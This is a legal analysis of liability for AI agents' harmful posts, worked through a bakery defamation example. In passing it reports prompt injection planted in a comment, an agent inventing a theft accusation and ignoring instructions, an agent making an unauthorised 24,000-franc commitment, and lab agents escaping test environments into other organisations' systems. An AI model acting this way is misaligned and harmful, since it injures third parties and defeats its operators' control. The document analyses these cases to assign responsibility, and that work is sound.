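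Spam and authenticity are stronger objections on a social network than in a shop. If Comet chooses a poor kettle, the customer who asked for it has to live with it, but if the bakery's agent replies to 5,000 strangers, most of the annoyance falls on them, and they never agreed to the arrangement. Some of them may also spend time answering because they think a person wrote to them. The bakery's owner could hire an employee to write those replies, but the cost would discourage her long before she reached 5,000.

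Rules against these harms can also protect a platform's business. Eliza Labs, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, sued X in August 2025 after X suspended its account. It accused X of obtaining technical information from it, demanding that it buy an expensive licence, and then launching competing AI products. The suit was based mainly on competition law, not on a user's right to delegate. It is unclear whether a court has since ruled on the allegations. X didn't need to accuse anyone of hacking to suspend the account, so the Perplexity decision would have been of little help to Eliza Labs.

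A reasonable right to delegate would treat an agent's private work for its user differently from actions that affect other people. There is a strong case for letting the bakery owner's agent read her messages or download her photographs, provided the access is secure. A platform should be able to require a label on an agent's public posts and replies and limit their number, but it would need a stronger reason to refuse a labelled agent that posts once a day.

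Such a right would also have to address why makers disguise their agents as people. If platforms can block every agent that identifies itself, makers have a reason to hide theirs, and platforms lose the information they need to control spam. Requiring agents to identify themselves would work better if platforms were also limited in how they could block agents that comply.

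## When the operator is liable for what the agent posts

An agent with valid access to an account can still publish something that gets its operator sued. For example, the bakery's agent might write and publish this post on the bakery's page while its operator, the bakery's owner, is asleep: "Ask Daniel Hartley why he left his last job. He was stealing from the till." Hartley owns the rival bakery and has never stolen anything.

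Hartley could argue that the owner was careless, or that she is vicariously liable, meaning she must answer for someone else's wrong even if she did nothing wrong herself. The second argument is familiar when an employee writes the post but much less certain when software does.

### Five ways to answer for another person's act

Suppose first that a human assistant, Mia, runs the page. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the definition in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees too.

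Mia has **actual authority** if, when she posts, she reasonably believes from the owner's words or conduct that the owner wants her to make the post. That authority can cover things the owner never mentioned, like the choice of courier in Riedl and Desai's overnight-mail example. If the owner had told Mia to publish the accusation, both would be liable for it.

An agent has **apparent authority** when outsiders reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a company that gave a man who shared its offices an email address at its domain. He used it to arrange to buy scrap railway cars, and his cheque for about $115,000 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an email address shows some connection with a company but not permission to buy railway cars for it. A bakery's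 official page is stronger evidence of authority, because readers have good reason to think the bakery is speaking. According to H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a law teaching text, a principal is liable when an agent uses apparent authority to commit a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or defamation).

**Ratification** is approval of an act after it has happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires a conscious, affirmative decision to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. If the owner learned exactly how Mia came to write the accusation and then shared it from her own account, the owner would probably have ratified it.

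**An employer's liability** is broader. It covers torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful and forbade the act. An act is outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The bakery's owner would probably be liable if Mia accused Hartley to win customers for the bakery, but probably not if Mia did it purely to settle a private quarrel. The rule applies only where the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done, so a client who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable in this way.

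**Negligence** in selecting, training, supervising or keeping an agent is the principal's own fault. H2O gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver knowing he likes to drive blindfolded.

Mia would also be liable for her own tort in all of these situations. Hartley can't sue the software, so he gets no compensation unless he can hold a person or company behind it liable.

### Software as an instrument

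US agency law doesn't treat AI agents as legal agents. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent because it isn't a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement takes the same position. A program is an instrument of the person using it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned, even if nobody could have anticipated the malfunction.

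An employer can sometimes escape liability because the employee went on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. DeMott rejects the comparison between a frolic and a malfunctioning program, so on this view an operator can't use that defence when an agent malfunctions.

But calling the agent an instrument doesn't make the owner liable for everything it does. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by somebody else, and an instrument such as a fax machine can't commit one. If the bakery's oven sets fire to the shop next door, the neighbour will usually have to show that the owner was careless with it. Hartley would similarly have to look for carelessness in how the agent's owner chose it, set it up and watched it.

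Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would apply the existing doctrines by analogy. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant a person's actual mental state, because courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it, for instance when they decide what a corporation intended. Courts could likewise use agency law and employers' liability to attribute an AI system's conduct to an identifiable human principal, without treating the system as a person. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

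*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, rejects the analogy between AI agents and agents in the legal sense. Agency law assumes that an agent loyally serves one principal, but the company that trained the model, the company hosting it, the developer who built the product and the user all influence what an AI agent does. Agency law also relies on people's fear of losing money, work or reputation, which software lacks. The test for employers' liability fits badly too, because courts have developed it around drunkenness, fatigue and personal motives, and an AI agent rarely has anything comparable. The paper concludes that it would be more natural to treat every deviation as within the scope of employment and hold the provider fully responsible.

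The bakery owner's carefulness is no defence to vicarious liability if a court treats the agent like Mia, but it may be a complete defence if the court treats the agent like the oven. The comparison to Mia gives Hartley better protection, but it also requires the court to decide that the owner, and not one of the companies behind the product, is the employer. *Agents Aren't Agents* finds no agency relationship in an example that looks very similar to the bakery's page, where a program automatically updates its user's blog under the user's name.

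Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take a position between these two. They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority or serving someone else's interests. That could make false accusations less common, but it gives courts no rule for deciding who should pay for one.

### What Moffatt and Mobley decided

Two cases come up constantly in this debate, and neither concerns an agent that posted on social media.

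In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt $650.88 in damages for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The tribunal found in February 2024 that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

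In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024) and described the chatbot as just a part of the airline's website. It therefore found the airline itself negligent and didn't need to hold it vicariously liable for the chatbot as if the chatbot were an employee.

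Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, this required a duty of care to him, a misleading statement made negligently, his reliance on it and a resulting loss. Hartley couldn't bring that claim because he knows the accusation is false and hasn't relied on it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of the law on automated tools, which seems about right. The decision is good authority for refusing to let a business deny responsibility for its chatbot, but it leaves open what happens when the business has taken reasonable care.

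Derek Mobley sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination, alleging that employers using its screening software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the federal claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants.

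The judge saw no reason to distinguish delegation to software from delegation to a person. Doing so, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Her reasoning gives some support to the analogy with human agents, but the legal agent in it was Workday, a company, not its software. She was also interpreting particular statutes and deciding only whether the case could proceed.

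Nobody has yet established that Workday discriminated. In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). On 10 November, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions.

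### What California's AB 316 rules out

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

A defendant can still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. AB 316 doesn't create a new duty. The general rule, set out in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Hartley would therefore still have to prove everything that defamation law requires.

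In a California court, the bakery owner couldn't use the agent's having acted on its own as a defence, but she could argue that she had limited it to photographs of bread, tested it for a month and had no reason to expect an accusation. Both arguments depend partly on the agent having acted on its own. Judges will have to decide when evidence of surprising behaviour is legitimate evidence about foreseeability and when it is being used to make the forbidden defence.

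### The accusation under five sets of facts

In most US states, Hartley, as a private person, would need to show that the post made a false factual claim about him, that other people saw it, and that the person he is suing was at least negligent about whether the claim was true. Many states treat an accusation of crime as harmful in itself. Whether the owner is liable then depends on how the post came about.

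If an operator typed "Post that Daniel Hartley stole from his last employer", Hartley doesn't need agency law to hold her responsible, because she used the agent to publish the accusation herself. She might still avoid liability if she had good grounds to believe it, such as a signed letter from the former employer. If she typed only "Tell people why Hartley left his last job" and the agent invented the theft, she still looks negligent, because she asked for a factual claim about a real person from software that is known to make things up and didn't check the result.

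**The post fell within the owner's instructions.** Perhaps she had told the agent to comment on the local food trade and "be blunt about competitors". The agent found a court report about a different Daniel Hartley and confused the two men. If Mia had made this mistake, the owner would be liable as her employer. Since an agent made it, Hartley would argue that the owner had told it to write bluntly about real people without having anyone check its posts. He would have a strong case, because confusing two people with the same name is a very predictable error.

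**The accusation went beyond her mandate.** Suppose Mia's only instruction was "grow our following". She would have had no actual authority to make the accusation, since no reasonable assistant would think the owner wanted it. She would probably still have been acting within the scope of her employment, because she was trying to win followers for the bakery. If software made the post instead, the owner can argue that nothing about posting pictures of bread suggested a risk of defamation. That argument gets weaker as incidents such as the matplotlib article become better known. Hartley could also point out that requiring the owner's approval for any post that names a person would have taken only a few minutes a week.

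The owner's instruction never to mention other bakeries is evidence of care. It wouldn't necessarily protect her if Mia had disobeyed it, because an employer can be liable for acts they forbade. With an agent, it matters whether the instruction had worked so far. This agent had already broken it by posting "Still queueing at Hartley's?" If the owner saw that post and left the agent running with the same access, she resembles the employer who keeps the blindfolded driver. If the accusation was the first time the agent had disobeyed her, she has a much better defence.

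**An outsider caused it.** A stranger might have planted the accusation in a comment, with an instruction for any AI managing the page to publish it. The stranger is the obvious person to sue, if Hartley can find him. The owner might also be negligent for letting an agent read strangers' comments and post without review, particularly if its maker had warned her about prompt injection. If a thief posted the accusation with a stolen access token, the owner's liability would depend on how carelessly she had kept the token. Apparent authority wouldn't help Hartley much against her in that case, because although readers may have thought the bakery was speaking, the thief got access by stealing the token and not through anything she had told them.

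The bakery might instead hire a marketing firm to run the AI agent. The firm is a legal person, so it can be the bakery's agent in the ordinary legal sense, and Hartley can sue it for its own negligence. The bakery may also be liable for the firm's conduct, depending on the traditional tests, including how much control the bakery had over the firm's methods. A small business that hires a firm and lets it choose its own methods may be less exposed to liability than one that runs the same AI agent itself.

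### Fault when nobody read the post

Negligence about the truth usually means that a writer or editor failed to check a claim. In the bakery case, no person wrote the claim or saw it before publication. A court can instead consider whether the owner was negligent earlier, when deciding what the agent could post and whether anyone would review it. This approach works reasonably well for a private person like Hartley.

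A public figure would find it harder to hold the operator liable. If the agent had accused the mayor, he would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the claim was false or published it despite serious doubts. The operator was asleep, so she neither knew the claim was false nor doubted it. The rule could therefore favour an operator who never reads her agent's posts over one who reads them and sometimes misses a false claim. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, but an operator who tells her agent not to ask before replying may be lazy rather than trying to avoid the truth.

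The agent's records could make this harder. Suppose its written reasoning includes "I have no source for the theft, but this will get attention." If Mia had written that in a notebook, it would be strong evidence against her. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, a court might treat the agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the owner. If the agent is only an instrument, the sentence is a record of how a machine worked, and Mia hadn't read it. I expect courts to hesitate to attribute it to her, because the actual malice rule exists to protect people who make honest mistakes about public figures.

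A lawsuit against Google may produce some law on how to prove what an AI company knew. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over false statements by Google's AI tools, and in July 2026 Google failed to get the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses a "sensational" theory of actual malice in the case, in which a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". But a model can invent an account of what its maker knew, just as it can invent a crime.

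### Leaving the post up

Hartley emails the owner at nine the next morning, explains that the accusation is false and attaches a letter from his former employer. She can no longer say that nobody knew, so if she leaves the post up, she has a much weaker excuse for the people who read it after his email than for those who read it overnight.

Ratification is a possible ground for liability, but it is hard to establish. Ignoring an email may not be the "conscious and affirmative decision" that the Ninth Circuit instruction requires. Pinning the post to the top of the page, or replying "Well, did you?", would come much closer. A California instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, also requires knowledge of all the material facts. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about unlawful text messages in which the court refused to find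 ratification because the sender hadn't been the defendants' agent. If software can't be an agent, a defendant could argue that its posts can't be ratified.

Defamation law has a more direct answer. In *Hellar v. Bianco*, a 1952 California case, a bar's owners were sued over a defamatory message on the wall of the men's toilet, which had stayed up after a complaint. The appeals court held that a jury could find the owners had republished the message by not removing it within a reasonable time. A post on a bakery's page is easier to remove than writing on a wall, but how far this rule applies to online posts is less settled, partly because US law gives special protection to hosts of other people's content.

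The complaint may never reach the owner, though. If Hartley sends a private message to the bakery's page, the agent might answer "Sorry you feel that way!" and mark the conversation as resolved. When a human agent receives information, the law often treats the principal as knowing it too. That rule doesn't obviously apply when the recipient is an instrument, such as software. But if the owner lets software answer all her messages, with no way for a serious complaint to reach a person, Hartley has another argument that the owner was negligent.

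She should take the post down, publish a correction and suspend the agent's posting rights. Before changing anything, she should save the transcript and the instruction file, since they may be her best evidence that she was careful.

### Germany and England

On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI summaries that had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users can check the sources and know AI can be wrong. The court rejected this because the summaries read as confident, self-contained answers.

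Google built the system as well as publishing its output, so the ruling doesn't directly decide the bakery's case. The reasoning would still help Hartley, because if a summary on Google's page is Google's statement, a post on the bakery's page looks like the bakery's. Heaton also cites an essay in which Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company would answer for what its AI writes as it would for the work of human writers.

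In England, Hartley wouldn't normally have to prove that the publisher was at fault. He would have to show that the post had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation, and the owner would then have to prove a defence such as truth. What she knew would therefore matter less. But English courts have also required knowing involvement in publishing the words before treating someone as a publisher at common law, so she could argue that she wasn't knowingly involved in a post she had never seen. She would have trouble persuading a court of this, because she had set up the agent to publish in the bakery's name.

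### A proposal based on interaction logs

In *Acting with AI* (June 2026), Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to which of three ways the person and the AI worked together. In pure tool use, a person controls each step. In collaborative planning, the person sets a goal and the AI chooses how to reach it, or the AI recommends something and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the AI pursues a goal that the person never endorsed.

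A court would classify the harmful step from the log. It would check whether a person had set a general goal, whether a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent's permissions allowed the step. It would also check whether the agent had taken a high-risk step, such as one affecting outsiders, without confirmation.

Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman hadn't authorised the sponsorship, but Yao classifies it as collaborative planning because it was a way of getting him to Davos. Like a client who hires an independent contractor, Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the method. Yao would therefore look for liability first with the developer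 or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking. Yao compares an agent that drifts to a goal of its own to an employee on a frolic, and in that case would shift liability from the user to the developer.

The accusation against Hartley would probably count as collaborative planning if the log showed that the agent was trying to attract followers. Yao treats the matplotlib case similarly. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear primary liability if the system could publish damaging claims without review. Yao wants agents to ask before taking high-risk actions, show how reliable their information is, check that they are still following the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

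The proposal is useful because it focuses on the harmful step instead of labelling the whole incident. Its legal analogies are weaker. DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee's frolic. The comparison with contractors is also incomplete, because a human contractor is liable for his own wrong, whereas the bakery's agent can't pay Hartley anything. Yao would hold the developer or deployer liable instead, but a bakery owner who installs OpenClaw on her own computer is arguably the deployer.

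If the owner's liability depends on her control over the agent's methods, vague instructions could protect her better than careful ones. Yao partly addresses this problem by increasing a user's share of the fault when she knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode. That should apply to an owner who types "grow our following", turns off approvals and leaves the agent unattended, but it's less clear how it would apply if approvals were off by default.

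Yao admits that the party most likely to be sued may control the log. With a program like OpenClaw, that party would often be the operator. Yao suggests that courts draw conclusions against a party whose records are missing or unreliable. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, that it is based mainly on US law, and that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking. The framework also wouldn't help Hartley if the person it identified had no money.

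## What model developers, software makers and platforms answer for

Daniel Hartley may want to sue the model developer, the software maker or the platform over the false claim that he stole from a till. The bakery's owner might have no money, or a court might decide that she took reasonable care. These companies' terms of service commonly make users responsible for what their agents do, but those terms matter much less to Hartley than to the owner.

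### What users agree to

Moltbook reversed its position on responsibility within two months of opening. According to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026), its first terms were five short rules. Under them, agents were responsible for the content they posted, and owners were expected to monitor their agents. Meta bought the site in March 2026 and replaced the rules within days. The new terms give agents no legal standing and make users "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do. According to AIChief, which quotes the terms, this applies "irrespective of whether such actions or omissions were intended".

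The first version had almost no legal effect because it held software responsible, which gave nobody a claim against anyone. The new version at least names a person who can pay, but it may also cover posts that the user had nothing to do with. In January, Moltbook's open database let outsiders post as any agent. If that happened again, a user would have to argue that a stranger's post wasn't an action of her agent, and she couldn't defend herself by saying she hadn't intended it. A court might refuse to let Meta rely on the clause after its own security failure, but the user would have to litigate the question.

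OpenAI has similar rules for its agents, which it calls dots. ConductAtlas, a tracker of changes to companies' terms, dates them to 30 September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access, authority and instructions agents get, and are responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set suitable limits and review what the agents do. The words "on your behalf" make it slightly easier for the bakery owner to dispute responsibility than Moltbook's clause does. She could argue that the voucher a stranger planted wasn't on her behalf, though OpenAI could reply that she chose to let the agent read strangers' comments.

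Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does for them in other software. The terms warn that actions may not "operate as you intended" and tell users not to rely on actions without checking them. Users can follow that advice only if they see a post before the agent publishes it.

The terms also limit what a user can recover. Suppose the owner, who has paid $20 a month for a year, settles with Hartley for $30,000 and blames the model. Anthropic caps its liability to her at six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, so she could recover at most $120. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at 12 months' fees, or $240 here, and exclude indirect losses. Both caps apply only as far as the law allows.

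If Hartley sues the developer instead, the developer may be able to recover the money from her. Anthropic requires every user to indemnify it, or reimburse it, for claims arising from their use of the service. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, which would probably include a bakery.

Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed the terms of four consumer AI products, found that all four implicitly leave the risk with the user, and that paying for a better plan makes little difference. OpenAI's agreement for businesses expressly rules out an agency relationship. Loyal Agents proposes that makers accept defined duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Without such duties, a company can advertise an assistant that acts for its user while promising very little about whose interests the assistant will serve.

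These terms don't bind Hartley, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. He never accepted Anthropic's liability cap, so it doesn't limit his claim, and Moltbook's clause about sole responsibility wouldn't stop him from suing Meta over a post there. The terms only help determine which of the other parties ends up paying. If the owner is bankrupt and can't reimburse Anthropic as she promised, Anthropic bears the loss.

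A chatbot's terms don't always bind even its users. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot Grok didn't give clear enough notice of xAI's terms, so a user could keep a privacy lawsuit in California although the terms required such cases to go to Texas (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).

### Defective software

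Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer without a contract with it. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida decided that the app could be a product for her claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

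That distinction is hard to apply to an agent that posts, because the lack of an approval step for posts about named people is a design choice, but the sentence about Hartley looks like expression. US product liability also mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so Hartley would do better with a claim for defamation or ordinary negligence.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the model is a defective component of someone else's agent, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the model developer or the software maker. Companies can't exclude or cap this liability by contract, so a $100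 limit would have no effect.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. For an agent, several of the directive's rules matter:

- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. "Nobody told it to do that" is therefore a poor defence.
- Warnings can't make an otherwise unsafe product safe. A notice that the agent may make mistakes wouldn't excuse a maker whose agent regularly ignored its users' limits.
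- If a third party exploits a weakness in a defective product, the manufacturer's liability stays the same. This rule could apply to prompt injection, although the injured person would first have to show that the agent was less secure than people may expect.
- A better product on the market doesn't by itself make an older one defective. Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted planted instructions far better than Opus 4.5 had, but that alone wouldn't prove a defect in Opus 4.5.

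A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence for that type of product. The defence would be hard to prove for prompt injection, which developers have studied and published figures on for years.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. Someone harmed by an agent could use this to obtain prompts and outputs they couldn't otherwise see, if the company had kept them. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, and if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

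### Why reputation isn't covered

These rules won't help Hartley much, because they compensate only certain kinds of damage. The directive doesn't mention reputation, but its list is closed, and a false accusation that costs someone customers isn't on it. Its explanatory notes add that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Some examples from the bakery show where the limits fall, assuming that a defect in the agent caused each harm:

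| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hartley's reputation suffers and customers leave | No | Neither loss is on the list |
| Hartley develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly | Personal injury includes damage to psychological health |
| The agent publishes a customer's private message | No | A privacy infringement, though data protection law may give a claim |
| The agent permanently deletes the owner's family photographs | Yes | It has destroyed data that she doesn't use for work |
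| The agent deletes the bakery's order records | No | The bakery uses this data for work |

Hartley's depression is a doubtful case for another reason. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a publisher isn't liable under it for the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the older directive, the EU's highest court held that harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that Hartley's illness came from reading a sentence, and he could reply that the defect was in the software that wrote and published it. Some lawyers expect such claims to be possible, and Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that leads a user to self-harm as an example of covered psychological damage.

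The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update can make one count as new. A software maker that adds unattended posting to an older chatbot may therefore bring it under the new rules.

Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. Whether a program such as OpenClaw is exempt therefore depends largely on why someone supplies it. Its creator joined OpenAI in February 2026, as Fortune reported, but that doesn't make the program a commercial product. If a company built OpenClaw into an agent it sold to bakeries, the company would answer for defects in the whole product, including OpenClaw.

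### Hosting a stranger's agent and running your own

In the US, platforms have a separate defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If the bakery's agent posts the accusation on X, X can rely on this defence, generally even if Hartley complains and X leaves the post up. In the EU, a host can lose its protection if it knows a post is illegal and doesn't act promptly.

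The Section 230 defence doesn't depend on whether the other party typed the post or used an agent. It can also bar claims other than defamation. In September 2026, a judge dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store on Section 230 grounds, though the plaintiffs may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

But Section 230 has become less useful to platforms. On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* that the law's main value had been ending weak cases early, before they became expensive. A platform might still defeat Hartley's claim, but only after paying for more of the litigation.

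Responsibility is different when a company runs the agent itself. Grok has its own account on X and replies publicly when people mention it. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, so that group hosts the replies, holds the account, built the agent and trained the model. The group is arguably also the operator, although the person who mentions Grok gives the instruction for each reply.

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used such instructions to have Grok undress or sexualise real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, ordinary photos from the internet were enough.

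Section 230 protects a service only against liability for another party's information, and anyone even partly responsible for creating content counts as a provider of it. Grok made the new image, although X could argue that the user supplied the photograph and asked for the change. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing on Section 230, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law doesn't protect content an AI generates. His remark wasn't a ruling, and the question still appears to be open for Grok. The better reading is that X isn't protected, because the harmful part of the image came from its own group's system.

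The user may also be liable. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. This was its first case of this kind against a user, and it was also facing lawsuits that blamed the company (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Both can be at fault, the user for requesting an illegal image and the company for supplying it. In September, a judge refused to pause or move a proposed class action by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

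The model developer would have the same difficulty as X with the bakery's post, because its model wrote the sentence about the till. The owner might try to use Section 230 herself, since it protects users of online services as well as providers, by arguing that the developer provided the accusation. That seems unlikely to work, because she set up the agent to write posts for her own page.

The European Commission is already investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its assessments because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform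 won't be able to leave its own agent out of the assessment by treating it as a separate product. The investigation can lead to fines but doesn't compensate the people in the pictures.

The EU also banned AI "nudification" tools, effective the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are more useful than enforcing existing rules. In the US, xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against such tools, and the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is largely unsympathetic to xAI but also criticizes the Minnesota law as too broad.

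### Disclosure and the Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The duty falls on the company that puts the system on the market, and open-source systems aren't exempt. If the bakery's agent answers a customer's private message, its maker should have built in a notice. That would be a change for much of the industry, since Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of default disclosure for most of the products they examined.

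The duty less clearly covers the rye photograph, because a public post isn't obviously a direct interaction with anyone. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A business that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A post about contaminated flour might count as a matter of public interest, but one about today's loaves wouldn't. These duties might lead some readers to trust the false accusation against Hartley less, but they wouldn't correct it.

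The Commission is also looking at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026, it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, via Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as this month. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

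The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't apply to these incidents. This exclusion fits some of OpenAI's training runs fairly well, including the one in which agents filled a German wiki with their notes.

But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could say that the testing met that description once agents were editing a volunteer's website. The companies could answer that the Act means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and they hadn't planned for the agents to get out. On the wording alone, the companies may have the stronger argument on that point. Their argument is weaker for any model already on sale when they tested it.

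A broad exemption would cover most of the well-documented cases of agents overstepping, because they come from tests and training. That would be strange, because the law would regulate the bakery's agent more closely than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Other laws would still apply, and the owner of a damaged website could sue without relying on the AI Act.

### Should liability move to developers as agents become more autonomous?

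Automated cars offer a model for moving liability from the driver to a company. A person who steers a car is responsible for the driving. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, the government can authorise a car to drive itself in specified conditions, and a company must then answer for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for that driving, but has to take over when the car signals them to. An earlier British law makes the insurer pay an accident victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

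The argument for treating agents this way is that an operator who sets only a goal has little control over each step. The bakery owner can't inspect or retrain the model. The companies behind her agent can change its behaviour for every customer at once, and they see many more failures than she does. If they had to pay for harmful posts, they would have a reason to require approval before an agent names a real person. A single judgment could close her bakery, while the companies can spread the cost through their prices.

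Operators, however, make more choices than a passenger, who picks only a destination. They choose the task, the account, the credentials and how much to review, and a task like "grow our following" has no shared set of rules comparable to traffic law. Some also give the agent combative instructions, as the operator of the matplotlib agent did. If developers were liable for all the harm, operators would have less reason to be careful. Developers might respond by monitoring far more of their customers' activity, or by refusing to let agents post at all.

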